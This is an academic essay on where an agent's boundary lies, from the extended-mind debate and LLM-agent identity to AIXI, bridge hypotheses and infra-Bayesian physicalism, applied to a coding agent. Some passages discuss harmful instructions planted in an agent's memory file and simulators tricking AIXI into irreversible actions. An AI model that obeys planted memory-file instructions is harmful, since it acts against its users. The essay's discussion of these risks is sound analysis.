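Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke that a pencil thought 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to the mathematician. Their point is that a thing can interact closely with a thinker without itself thinking. Lassiter and Kagan (2013), in *The coupling-constitution fallacy*, describe the alleged mistake as a step from "x is coupled to y" to "x and y constitute z", and argue that the charge fails. Aizawa (2012), in *The coupling-constitution fallacy revisited*, holds that most people recognise the simplest arguments of this kind as fallacious, but that defenders of extended minds underestimate how often they still rely on them.

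Clark replied in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that the objection doesn't undermine the argument for the extended mind, because a defender needs to show only that the notebook is part of a system that thinks. The joke works because a pencil is obviously not a thinker, but no single neuron believes that 2 + 2 = 4 either, and neurons are still parts of people who do.

Adams and Aizawa are right that coupling alone proves little. A coding agent may run a test script after every edit and use the result to choose its next edit, but this is no reason to count the script as part of the agent. The argument about Otto, however, also rests on the claim that his notebook does the job of a memory, so a critic has to show that it does a different job.

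One way to do that is to say that thoughts have meaning of their own, while ink on a page means something only because people have agreed how to read it. Defenders answer that some ordinary thinking also relies on conventions. For example, someone who solves a logic problem by picturing overlapping circles is thinking, even though the circles mean what they do only by convention.

The philosopher Robert Rupert raised a different objection in 2004 by comparing notebooks with human memory. When people learn to pair one word with a second and then with a third, the old pairing usually interferes with the new one. People also remember material better if they produced part of it themselves. A notebook need not show either effect. Defenders can reply that a Martian whose memory never suffered interference could still have beliefs, so these details can't be essential to believing.

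Rupert argues instead that the mind is embedded in its surroundings but doesn't extend into them. On his view, Otto depends heavily on his notebook, and psychologists can't explain what he does without mentioning it, but it remains a tool he uses. This view predicts the same behaviour as the extended one, since on either view Otto gets lost without his notebook. Clark and Chalmers object that the embedded view adds a pointless step to every explanation of what Otto does. He wants to go to the museum, believes that the address is in the notebook, and reads it there. Rupert thinks the extended view has a bigger problem, because psychologists study how people learn and develop over years and need a subject that lasts, whereas a person and a borrowed calculator form a system that lasts a few minutes.

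Another worry is that the mind would spread without limit. If a notebook can be part of Otto's mind, perhaps a telephone directory or the whole internet can be too. Clark and Chalmers use their conditions to limit what counts as part of the mind. They think the internet would fail several of these conditions for most people, though some files on a person's computer might meet them, and they accept that some cases have no definite answer.

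Kirchhoff argues in *Extended cognition and constitution* that arguments from parity lead either to this spread, which he calls cognitive bloat, or to a deadlock over how finely to describe a thing's role. If we describe memory coarsely, as storing information that guides action, it shares its role with Otto's notebook but also with many other things. If the description is fine enough to include interference between word pairs, the notebook no longer fits it. Clark and Chalmers use their conditions to try to find a level in between. These conditions don't follow from the parity principle itself, and their best support is that they fit the clear cases.

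### Blankets around brains and tools

Both sides have tried to settle the matter with Markov blankets, the statistical boundaries between inside and outside. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy starts from the theory that the brain predicts its sensory input and tries to reduce its errors. On this theory, the brain has to infer everything outside its blanket from the signals that reach the blanket. Hohwy places the blanket at the sense organs and at the points, mostly in the spinal cord, where the brain's commands to the muscles end. On this view, Otto's notebook and his hands are both outside his mind, among the hidden causes of what he sees.

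Clark accepts much of this theory of the brain but denies that it picks out a single boundary. Cells, organs and whole organisms all have blankets, and a person with a tool may have one too. Blankets can also change over a lifetime, as when a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. Hohwy can agree that there are many blankets, but he favours the system that keeps its prediction errors lowest over the long run, which he takes to be the one inside the skull and spine.

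That answer depends on a standard of success and a period of time, neither of which comes from the blanket. Over an afternoon in New York, Otto with his notebook would make fewer errors about where things are than Otto without it. So the dispute is mostly about which system psychologists should try to explain, as it was between Rupert and Clark.

### People who think with AI

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark applies the idea to people who work with AI. He argues that humans naturally build hybrid thinking systems, and that recognising this should change how we think about the technology's dangers and benefits. He doesn't regard such extension as good or bad in itself. According to New Scientist, however, he is concerned that people who rely on online services for their thinking are vulnerable if a power cut or other failure makes those services unavailable.

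A language model is a doubtful addition to a human mind by the standards that Otto's notebook meets. It may be easy to reach, but it makes mistakes, so a sensible user checks its output, whereas Otto accepts his notebook's entries automatically. The more carefully the user checks, the less the model resembles the notebook. A user who accepts everything comes closer to meeting the standards but also accepts the model's mistakes.

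This also means that the coding agent's boundary could include its user, or the user's boundary could include the agent. Clark and Chalmers see no reason in principle why one person's mental states couldn't be partly made up of another's, if the two trust and rely on each other enough. If they are right, a system could be both part of someone's mind and an agent in its own right, and the two boundaries would overlap.

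### What unit a language-model agent is

Philosophers who ask what a language-model agent is usually begin with ordinary conversations. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. He says it has quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, meaning that its behaviour makes sense as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it does. This standard is low enough that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has a quasi-belief about the shape of the flat, an example from Chalmers that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*.

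Hardware is a poor candidate for the unit because one reply may come from a server in New York and the next from one in Texas. Shiller (2025) points out in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors* that the processors also mix together the computations for many conversations. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares a conversation to an online shopping cart, which runs on machines around the world but is still one cart to the customer.

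*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews most of the candidates and adds two that involve personas. A persona is a stable character a model can adopt, such as the helpful assistant, with its own values and traits. The candidate in the last row of the table, the whole system, comes from people who write about agents with files and tools.

| Candidate | What it is | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
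| Model | The function fixed by the design and weights | It behaves very differently in different conversations |
| Physical instance | Particular hardware running the model | One conversation can use many machines, and one machine can serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | One model running on one conversation, on any hardware | It ends if the service switches models midway |
| Thread | A chain of instances, each of which inherits the conversation | The models in the chain may work very differently inside |
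| Persona in one conversation | The part of a virtual instance that keeps one character | A new persona starts with access to the old one's memories |
| Persona across conversations | The mechanisms in a model that produce one character | Its conversations may share no memories |
| Whole system | The model with its memory, tools and harness | It is unclear where the system stops |

Chalmers prefers the thread because a conversation seems to continue when the service switches models. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects every candidate that lasts through a conversation. He thinks the steps of a conversation share only a transcript and similar weights, which is too little to make a lasting individual, so the impression of one is an illusion.

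Beckmann and Butlin reply that much more passes between the steps. As a language model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them when it produces later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and 8 sets of stored results in each, the prediction at token 101 draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 separate links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of the stored results work like intentions. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of the word "rabbit" became active before the model began the line.

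A different model can't use these stored results. If the service switched models after "His hunger", the new one would have to process the transcript from the beginning, and might aim for "habit" instead of "rabbit". Beckmann and Butlin therefore think a conversation that switches models probably contains several minds in succession, and they prefer the virtual instance to the thread.

Birch could reply that the transcript and weights may still be the only lasting link, even if a great deal happens whenever the model uses them. Beckmann and Butlin accept that the same model can rebuild almost exactly the same stored results from the transcript, as services routinely do when they move a conversation between servers. The links are even weaker for a coding agent when its harness replaces a long context with a shorter version. The model then has to build new stored results from different text,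 and the only earlier work that survives is what the shorter version and the memory file contain.

Congdon argues against treating a thread as one continuing agent. He expects that text would still make sense if two models took turns producing single tokens. If so, a coherent conversation is poor evidence that one agent persists through it. He suggests that threads, if they exist at all, exist only at the level of single tokens, each produced from the preceding text by a model's weights.

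In some conversations a model drifts away from its assistant persona and starts to describe itself as conscious. Beckmann and Butlin gave the model Qwen 3 32B such a conversation, then altered only the stored results for its own turns, shifting them by about 15% towards the assistant persona. They asked each version ten times who it was. The unaltered version always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered one always called itself a language model. The experiment is small, but it suggests that a persona lasts from one turn to the next partly through what the model has stored.

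A lasting character still need not be a lasting individual. In *This Is So Claude!*, Loi (2026) compares a model's manner to a guitarist's style, which listeners can recognise in a solo they have never heard and other musicians can copy. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) locates AI characters in the interaction between model and user, much as two people playing Dungeons & Dragons sustain their characters together. On that view, the user helps sustain the character, and the model's weights cannot contain all of it.

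The case for counting files and tools as part of the agent is stronger for agents that act over long periods. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) compares the language model inside such an agent to a cerebral cortex, which handles most of the cognitive processing. The agent's beliefs, plans and observations are stored in files in ordinary language. In a simulated town called Smallville, for example, each character has a growing record of its experiences. A program feeds the important entries to the model, which writes a plan for the next day. Without the record, the model could still write plans, but they would no longer follow from that character's past.

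*Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (November 2026) separates an agent's persona from its history. According to the paper, two agents can have the same persona but different memories, and an agent can keep its history when engineers replace its model. An agent's memories of its own past are mostly in its context and external files, while its goals and beliefs may be there or in the weights.

Researchers in robotics have adopted the whole system as a working definition. Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a survey published in November, define an embodied agent, by which they mean one with a real or simulated body, as

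A = (F, H, B)

F is the foundation model that makes the important decisions, H is the harness and B is the body. The harness consists of tools, memory and orchestration (the software that controls when to call the model and when to stop). All of these belong to the agent wherever they run, so the model can be in a distant data centre and the harness on a desk beside the robot. A coding agent is (F, H) because it has no body.

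Under this definition, a component's category depends on its role, so a model trained to control robots is the foundation model if it makes the high-level decisions, but a tool if another model calls on it. The body counts as part of the agent because the agent can change it, for instance by choosing a different gripper. Sutton and Barto's rule also depends on what an agent can change, but it places a robot's motors and joints in the environment. Dong and colleagues include hand-held tools in the body and leave the objects that the robot manipulates in the environment, so a hammer presumably becomes part of the body when the robot stops just moving it and starts hitting nails with it. They use the definition to organise a large body of research and don't argue that it is the only correct one.

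Asking the models does not settle the question either. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five models to identify with different things, then asked them whether an identical copy running elsewhere was the same self. On average, versions trained to identify with their weights said yes 70% of the time, and those trained to identify with their weights, tools, access and memory said yes 90% of the time. Versions trained to identify with a single running process never said yes. The answers followed the training, so they are not independent evidence of where the agent ends.

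### The memory file as Otto's notebook

A coding agent's memory file is the closest thing it has to Otto's notebook. The parity principle needs some adjustment to apply here, because a coding agent has no head. The nearest equivalent is its weights, where engineers can also store information through further training. If they trained a model to know which command runs a project's tests, most people would count that knowledge as the model's own. By the adjusted principle, a line in the memory file that has the same effect on the model's behaviour should count too.

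The harness determines whether the file is constantly available. It could copy the whole file into the context at the start of every session, so that the model never acts without it, or it could let the model decide when to open it. In the second case, the file would less clearly count as part of the agent if the model often guessed the test command without looking. Clark and Chalmers similarly say that a diary counts less clearly as part of someone's memory if the person often answers "I don't know" without opening it.

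The model can easily access the file while it is short. If the file is too long for the context window, the model has to search it and can miss the relevant line. A slow search wouldn't matter much, but Clark and Chalmers are reluctant to call information a belief when someone has to struggle to retrieve it and gets mixed results.

The condition of automatic endorsement is harder to meet. An agent that reads a test command in its file and runs it straight away treats the line as Otto treats an address in his notebook. A more careful agent first checks the line against the repository, as it might check a stranger's advice. Engineers have good reason to want this check, because the user and other programs may be able to add harmful instructions to the file. But the check weakens the case for counting the file as part of the agent.

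A file can still be part of the agent even if others can edit it. A surgeon could alter Inga's brain and engineers can retrain a model's weights, and Clark and Chalmers say that the mere possibility of tampering doesn't deprive anyone of a belief. But actual edits by others break the link with past endorsement. Suppose the model wrote seven of the ten lines in a file and the user added three. If past endorsement is necessary, the agent's boundary runs through the file and leaves out the user's three lines, at least until the agent reads and accepts them.

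If past endorsement isn't necessary, a malicious line could become one of the agent's beliefs as soon as someone saved it, before the agent had read it. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe information that somebody had slipped into his notebook, but they deliberately leave the question open. This is a problem for a functional account because a forged line and a genuine one can play exactly the same role once saved, even though their histories differ. Their roles would differ if the harness recorded who wrote each line and the model took that into account.

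Whether an agent endorsed its notes in the past also depends on what counts as the agent. When engineers replace the model but keep the file, all the existing notes were endorsed under the old weights. If the agent is the weights, a different agent endorsed those notes, but if it is the whole system, the same agent endorsed them and has since had its model replaced. The conditions can therefore help to decide whether a file belongs to an agent only after someone has decided whether that agent survives a change of model.

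## The boundary as a bridging law between physics and experience

The accounts so far consider how someone studying a system from outside could identify which part of it is the agent. An agent that models the world faces its own version of this question. A complete physical description of the coding agent's server would include the voltage in every transistor, but not which of those voltages the agent observes. To test a physical theory against its observations, the agent needs a further belief about which physical events those observations are. On the fifth account, this is a belief about where the agent is in the world, and like any other belief it can be wrong.

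### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Theorists usually approach the problem through Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. The method predicts how a sequence of symbols will continue by considering every computer program that could have printed it. A program p that is ℓ(p) bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ(p)), so each extra bit halves the weight. Whenever a new symbol arrives, the method discards the programs that would have printed a different one. The total weight of a sequence x is

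M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), over all programs p whose output begins with x

In universal induction, the continuation with the most weight is the most probable. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) defends the method as a general formal account of inductive reasoning. The method combines Bayesian updating with algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

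Solomonoff induction is attractive mainly because its total loss is bounded. If a program of 1,000 bits generates the sequence, the method loses at most 1,000 bits relative to that program, however long the sequence runs. Losing one bit means giving half as much probability to what happened. No computer can run the method exactly, because there is no general way to find out which of the infinitely many programs will ever print another symbol.

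AIXI, which Marcus Hutter designed, extends the method from prediction to action. Each hypothesis ν is now an environment, a program that takes in AIXI's actions and gives probabilities for its observations, which include its rewards. AIXI's overall prediction, ξ, adds these up:

ξ(observations | actions) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × ν(observations | actions)

K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. AIXI takes whichever action leads to the highest expected total reward.

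Each hypothesis ν takes an action as input and outputs an observation. No ν includes the calculation that chooses the action, so AIXI never has to represent itself as a physical thing. It couldn't do so exactly anyway, because every ν is computable and AIXI isn't. With a camera and a mirror, it could learn that there is a computer behind the camera, but it has no hypothesis in which that computer does AIXI's reasoning. This is why it can't foresee what an anvil dropped on the computer would do to it. Some variants also predict their own actions, but standard AIXI takes its actions as given.

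In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares writes that an embedded agent instead has to use its sensory data to infer a universe that contains the agent and computes it.

### Cai and the tiles

Bensinger, in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, explains the difficulty with an imaginary agent called Cai. Cai sees colours in groups of four and has to predict the next group. The colours are cyan (C), yellow (Y) and magenta (M):

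CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY ????

Cai assumes that it lives in a three-by-three grid of tiles. Each tile is black, white or grey, and its next state depends only on the tiles directly above, below and beside it. Cai also assumes it is the black tile in the centre, so only four tiles can affect its senses. It guesses that the colours in each group are those of the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order.

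Cai still needs laws for the tiles and a rule that connects tiles to colours. At least two hypotheses fit all the colours so far.

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| How tiles look to Cai | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow, grey looks magenta | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan |
| How tiles change | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap, but some white tiles turn black and some black tiles turn white | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap, and nothing else changes |

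Hypotheses A and B explain the third group, CYCM, differently. Its third colour is cyan, where the other groups have yellow. According to A, the northern tile really turned black, and the laws need exceptions to explain how. According to B, the tile was grey and only looked cyan. The hypotheses also differ on the tiles that Cai can't see and the colours it will see next.

A rule that links tiles to colours is a bridge rule. Bensinger calls it a bridge hypothesis when the agent treats it as uncertain and revises it based on evidence.

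Besides covering the senses, bridge hypotheses can link a decision to the movement it causes, or a feeling of running out of memory to the state of a memory chip. Cai will need some hypotheses like these too, because its reasoning is far too complex to fit in a single black tile. Either the reasoning happens outside the grid, or the grid has finer structure than Cai supposes. In the second case, Cai has to form a belief about where it ends by working out which of the finer tiles do its thinking.

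Even an agent that describes the world in its own terms needs a bridging law. Suppose an AI translates what it sees into 0s and 1s, then looks at its own transistors through a microscope and finds that each has a positive or negative voltage. It still has to work out whether a positive voltage is a 0 or a 1.

Bensinger objects to designers building in one fixed bridge rule instead of having the AI work one out, because the designers aren't certain how the AI's perceptions arise from physics, and making the AI certain wouldn't make the rule correct. A fixed rule is especially risky if the hardware may change. For example, a coding agent with a built-in belief that it runs on one particular server would be wrong as soon as an engineer moved it to another.

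### What a bridge costs

An agent that prefers simple hypotheses has to weigh the simplicity of its physics against that of its bridge. Suppose Cai's two hypotheses have the following lengths, which are invented for illustration.

| | Physics | Bridge | Total | Initial weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 300 bits | 20 bits | 320 bits | 2^(−320) |
| Hypothesis B | 200 bits | 110 bits | 310 bits | 2^(−310) |

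B is 2^(−310) / 2^(−320) = 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as probable as A. Both hypotheses have perfectly predicted the colours so far, so the evidence doesn't change this ratio. Counting only the physics would favour B by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, while counting only the bridge would favour A by a factor of 2⁹⁰.

Ignoring the complexity of either the physical world or the bridge leads to absurd results. If complex bridges carry no penalty, the universe could consist of a single apricot, with a separate rule connecting each of its atoms to some complicated experience. If bridges have to be extremely simple, the agent will conclude that the world is made of objects shaped just like its own mental states, because nothing else would match its experience so directly.

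Adding the length of the bridging law to the length of the physical laws gives a bit of each the same weight, for no obvious reason. Physicists looking for simple laws don't usually count the length of a description of their own eyes. Bensinger shows that an agent needs some policy on this trade-off but doesn't say which one is right.

### Whether AIXI already has a bridge

AIXI may not need a separate bridge hypothesis. A program that predicts a camera's images can contain a simulation of physics, followed by instructions for finding the camera in the simulation and reading its pixels. Those instructions are a bridge, and AIXI learns them the way it learns everything else. The instructions may be long, but the guarantee limits how much prediction error their length can add.

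Kosoy and Appel give several replies to this defence in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. One is that practical learning methods don't share Solomonoff induction's guarantee. Suppose an agent gets a reward only if it enters the right password. A four-digit password takes about 13 bits to describe and has 10,000 possibilities, while an eight-digit password takes about 27 bits and has 100 million. Doubling the length of the description squares the number of possibilities to try, so a bridging law with a long description could be very slow to learn.

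Another reply concerns events that are simple to describe in terms of the agent's observations but complicated to describe in physics. If someone throws a towel over the camera, every pixel goes black, which takes few bits to state in terms of observations. AIXI therefore gives significant weight to the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until every pixel is black, and that a constant of nature then changes. A physicist would dismiss this hypothesis, because cameras and towels have no special role in the laws of physics. One towel would refute it, but AIXI would have used the wrong probabilities for every decision before then, and some decisions can't be reversed.

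AIXI also can't use theories about its own origins. The theory of evolution gains support from explaining why we exist, and it helps us predict that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. AIXI takes its own existence for granted, so it gives a theory no credit for explaining that existence.

The oddest reply is that intelligent beings in a hypothetical universe with simple laws could deceive AIXI in order to influence our universe. They would simulate what AIXI observes here and record it somewhere easy to describe, such as the spins of certain electrons. The bridge from their universe to AIXI's observations would then be much shorter than the bridge from ours. If the simulation hypothesis is 100 bits shorter overall, AIXI will consider it 2¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the hypothesis that it is in our universe. The simulators could then make the simulation depart from reality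 at a critical moment to trick AIXI into an irreversible action. In *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Kosoy told Filan that this seems absurd at first, but that she finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it. The argument depends on the simulators being able to predict a great deal about our universe from theirs.

A simpler reply is that AIXI can learn only one kind of bridge. Its hypotheses can locate the camera but not the reasoning that uses the camera's images. This limit may hardly matter for a coding agent that nobody tampers with. It does matter if another program can overwrite the agent's running context or an engineer can retrain its weights, because both change how the agent turns observations into actions.

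### An agent that its world computes

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, remove the boundary in two stages. They first store the agent's code and memory in the environment, which can then alter or erase them. At each time step, the agent proposes its next policy, and the environment returns the policy it will actually have. A separate machine with unlimited computing power still runs the agent's computations. In the second stage, the environment runs these computations instead, so the agent gets only as much time and memory as the environment provides.

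Actions and observations are now just changes to shared memory, and they drop out of the mathematics. The remaining choice is which bits to start with. The best agent is the initial program π₁, of no more than a set length, with the highest value V(π₁), where

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ)]

The sum covers every possible πₜ, the state of the agent's part of the world at step t. ρ gives the probability of each state, u scores the history up to that point, and γₜ sets how much step t counts.

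Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. If the limit is 100 bits, the designer can fill a ten-by-ten square of cells in any of 2¹⁰⁰ ways. Suppose the agent scores 1 for every step that a certain pattern, its "heart", survives. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart. The best square is the one whose heart survives longest on average, and a large enough square might have to learn about its surroundings and dodge the gliders.

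This agent has a sharp boundary only at the start. Orseau and Ring say that once it interacts with its environment, the boundary "may quickly blur or disappear". From then on, πₜ only picks out whatever part of the world the score depends on, and a modeller could let it cover the entire grid. Orseau and Ring list "Who is the agent?" and "What is an agent?" among the questions their framework lets people discuss, but they don't answer them.

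The main objection to Orseau and Ring's formula is that a designer can use it to decide what to build, but an agent cannot use it to work out where it is. They say that only the people who write the initial program make genuine choices. The formula needs no bridging law because nobody inside the world is comparing a theory with observations. It also requires ρ, a probabilistic account of how the whole universe behaves, and they admit they have little insight into what ρ is for our universe.

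In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) agree that this framework fits the real world better than the traditional one, but show that an agent can have problems if it treats its future versions as ordinary parts of the environment. In one model based on formal logic, a naive agent can put off an important task forever because each version concludes that a later one will do it. Orseau and Ring avoid such problems by ranking initial programs by their results. A program that procrastinates forever gets a low score, so the best program will procrastinate only as much as is worthwhile. This ranking helps a designer who can calculate the scores, but it doesn't specify how the program should reason.

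### Searching physics for a program

Kosoy and Appel keep the agent's point of view but replace the bridging law with a search for the agent's own program. The agent knows its source code, which takes in a history of observations and actions and produces the next action. Given a physical theory with no special observer, the agent asks whether the universe the theory describes would run this program, and on what inputs. If the theory is true, the agent should expect to see those inputs.

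They use two sets of possibilities. Φ contains the possible states, or whole histories, of the physical world. Γ contains "computational universes", each of which assigns an output to every program. Most of these universes assign the wrong output to some programs. In one, for example, a program that multiplies 7 by 9 outputs 42. An agent can't work out the result of every program, so it has to treat many of these universes as possible. A theory is a joint belief about programs and physics. It might include, for example, the belief that the number on a calculator's screen will match the output of the program the calculator runs.

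The bridge transform is a mathematical operation that takes such a theory and adds which facts about programs the physical world settles.

| | Possibilities it covers | What each one specifies |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Γ × Φ | What every program outputs (γ) and the state of the physical world (φ) |
| Output | Γ × 2^Γ × Φ | The same γ and φ, plus the set α of computational universes that the physical facts leave open |

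2^Γ is the set of all subsets of Γ, so α can be any subset that contains γ. Ogren (2025), in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, explains α with the same multiplication. If 7 × 9 is 63 in every member of α, the universe has carried out this multiplication. If it is 16 in some members and 42 in others, nothing physical depends on the answer, so nobody has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in a seven-by-nine grid.

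The transform tests whether the physical world would look different if a program had a different output. Suppose that, under some theory, a lamp is on 10% of the time if a program outputs 0 and 70% of the time if it outputs 1. The two predictions overlap by min(0.1, 0.7) + min(0.9, 0.3) = 0.4, so the probability that the universe runs the program is at least 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. The universe would certainly run the program if the predictions didn't overlap, and there would be no evidence that it did if they were identical.

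The agent applies this test to itself to find out whether a theory predicts that it will see a red room. It supposes first that its program raises the left hand when given a red room as input, and then that its program raises the right hand instead. If the theory describes a different physical world in each case, it predicts that the agent will see a red room.

This test resembles the interventions in the causal account, but no experimenter can change what a fixed program outputs on a fixed input, so we can make the comparison only within a theory.

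Ordinary probability isn't enough for the test. The transform counts a program as not running only if the theory would allow its output to be switched freely. Suppose nothing physical depends on a program, and the theory gives outputs of 0 and 1 a probability of ½ each. Switching every output to 0 would give 0 a probability of 1, which contradicts the theory. So the program counts as running even though nothing physical depends on it, and almost every other program counts as running too.

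Kosoy and Appel therefore use their earlier theory, infra-Bayesianism. In this theory, a belief is a set of probability distributions, and the agent prepares for the worst one in the set. If the set contains every probability from 0 to 1 for the program's output, the switch contradicts nothing, and the program can count as not running.

Their approach addresses several problems they find in AIXI. A theory in which physics changes when the camera goes black has to identify the camera in physical terms, so it is no longer simple. Theories that explain the agent's existence get credit for it. Deceptive simulations are still possible, but they no longer have the huge advantage of a shorter bridge.

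AIXI-like agents might gain some of these benefits on their own. Kosoy told Filan that an agent with a computer to experiment on might be able to run a short version of its own code and so discover a physicalist theory.

The original version restricts what an agent can want. The transform can never establish that a program is not running, because a more detailed description of the world might always reveal that it is. An agent that prepares for the worst case therefore gains nothing by trying to keep a program from running. Kosoy and Appel call this the monotonicity principle. Under it, an agent cannot want a simulation of someone's suffering not to exist, and a selfish agent must regard its own death as the worst possible outcome and extra copies of itself as never harmful. In a review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* a year later, Kosoy called this the strongest objection and said that every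 solution she knew involved accepting something philosophically strange.

Ogren presents a new version of the transform, with mathematics by Kosoy, that lets an agent conclude that a program isn't running. This removes the monotonicity principle, but it sacrifices a desirable property of the original, that learning more about the world should only rule possibilities out. Given a theory on which every combination of programs and physics is possible, the new transform gives the result that programs and physics are unconnected, which more information can overturn. Nobody has yet proved that a physicalist agent of this kind can learn efficiently, or that any one version of the transform is the correct one.

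The search also has to start from a program, and the coding agent's server runs at least two candidates, the model alone and the model with its harness. We can use the transform to find where each one runs, but not to determine which one is the agent.

### One computation in many places

In updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT), a decision is the output of a computation that may run in several places at once. A UDT agent chooses a complete map from inputs to outputs by evaluating what would happen if every instance of the computation followed it. It therefore doesn't have to work out which instance it is before it acts.

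The two robots that Demski and Garrabrant describe have the same code and the same experiences. Suppose each can either take £1 or give the other £3. If a robot identifies with its own body, it treats the other's choice as fixed, so it takes the £1, which leaves it £1 better off whatever the other does. Both robots reason this way, and each ends up with £1. If a robot instead identifies with the computation, it recognises that both bodies will do the same thing, so it gives, and each ends up with £3. A robot that identifies with the computation has a boundary that contains both bodies, and would also contain any predictor that ran the same code to find out what the robots would do.

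Kosoy and Appel object that this includes too much. Somebody could run the agent's code with false memories as input, and the agent would be responsible for what that instance did as well. An agent that gives full weight to such instances can't trust its memory, so it can't learn. They therefore make the agent responsible only for instances with a continuous history, meaning that the universe also ran the program at each earlier step and that the agent would have taken the actions it remembers. Anaesthesia doesn't break the history, because the history is a sequence of inputs and outputs and doesn't require the hardware to be continuously active.

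It is also unclear how alike two computations have to be to count as the same agent. If an engineer changes one line of the coding agent's harness, the old and new versions compute different functions, although they may give the same output almost every time. On a strict reading, they are two agents, and we can't infer anything about the new version's choices from the old one's. A looser reading requires someone to choose a measure of similarity.

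A commenter on *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, another essay in Bensinger's series, doubts that UDT needs to do without a fixed boundary. The commenter suggests that a UDT agent could have a component that digitizes its sensory data, after which UDT would choose an output and send it to the agent's motors. This doubt is reasonable for the coding agent, since the text in its context is already in a definite format. But the design relies on the boundary the engineers drew. If another program alters the agent's weights, the change bypasses the component that handles its inputs, and the agent again needs some belief about which physical things compute its choices.

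### When a physical process runs a program

Infra-Bayesian physicalism and UDT both depend on whether a physical process runs a given program. If any labelling of physical states is allowed, it is far too easy to show that it does. For example, a rock passes through a series of temperatures as it warms in the sun. Someone could write a table that matches each temperature to a step in the coding agent's last session, and then say that the rock was running the coding agent. All the structure of the session would come from the table, just as all the structure comes from the bridge in the apricot universe.

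The bridge transform handles the rock well: it gives no reason to think that the rock runs the coding agent's program, because the rock would have warmed in the same way whatever the program did. But the test has surprising results in other cases. If laying out 63 objects in a grid counts as multiplying 7 by 9, then an accurate printout of the coding agent's next command should count as an instance of the agent, because the printout would look different if the program had a different output. This suits a decision theorist, who wants an agent to take account of every reliable prediction of its behaviour, but it is a strange result for anyone who wants to know which machine to switch off.

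Counting an agent's copies is also difficult. Kosoy gave Filan the example of two servers in different rooms that run the same AI. They seem to be two copies, and perhaps they still are if somebody moves the servers into the same room. But a single computer might calculate every byte twice to guard against errors, or have unusually thick wires, and it is hard to say where two copies become one. Kosoy concludes that the number of copies with the same history isn't a meaningful quantity. A physicalist agent considers only whether the universe runs a copy of it with a given history.

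The result of the test can also depend on who applies it. If a theory already specifies what a program outputs, the transform always counts that fact as settled by the physical world. A well-informed agent and a poorly informed one could therefore disagree about which programs the same universe runs. Kosoy and Appel suggest resolving this by treating an agent's memory of a fact it has learned about a program as part of the physical world, so that other agents who know about the memory should agree that the world settles the fact. They hope to use this to prove that physicalist agents in the same universe would agree about which programs it runs, but they don't yet have a proof.

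## Whether the accounts pick out the same agent

If an agent has a real boundary, different accounts should put it in the same place. We can test this simply by checking which of the coding agent's seven parts each account includes in the agent.

### Five verdicts on the coding agent

The table describes a case in which the weights stay frozen, the harness copies the memory file into the context at the start of every session, and the user and other people sometimes edit the files. A part is "open" under an account if someone must make a further choice before the account determines whether the part belongs to the agent.

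| Account | Inside | Outside | Open | Reason, and the choice that would settle the open cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modeller's choice | None | None | All seven parts | Any division gives a usable frame, so the modeller has to choose a purpose |
| Markov blanket | Running context (assumed as a starting point) | Memory file, repository, test script, user | Weights, harness | Other people change the outside parts without going through the context. Someone has to choose the data and the leak to tolerate |
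| Intervention | Weights | Repository, test script | Running context, harness, memory file, user | The weights help to produce the decision rule, which responds to the repository and the tests. Someone has to choose the variables and the time span |
| Functional unit | Weights, running context | Repository, test script | Harness, memory file, user | These parts do the work of thinking and short-term memory. Someone has to choose how finely to describe a part's role |
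| Bridging law | Weights | Memory file, repository, test script, user | Running context, harness | Every candidate program includes the model. Someone has to choose which program is the agent |

Leaving aside the modeller's choice, no part is inside on all of the other accounts. The weights are the obvious candidate, but the blanket account can't place them. A blanket depends on how quantities vary together, and frozen weights don't vary. If W stands for the weights, E for the environment and B for the blanket, there is no uncertainty about W for E to remove:

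I(W; E | B) = H(W | B) − H(W | E, B) = 0 − 0 = 0

In records from a single model, the weights don't vary, so the leak is the same whichever side of the boundary they are on. The same is true of the harness's code unless someone changes it during the task. In records from several models, the weights would vary, and treating them as outside the boundary would create a leak, because the text in the context depends on which model is running. So on this account, whether the model falls inside the boundary depends on which records someone decides to analyse.

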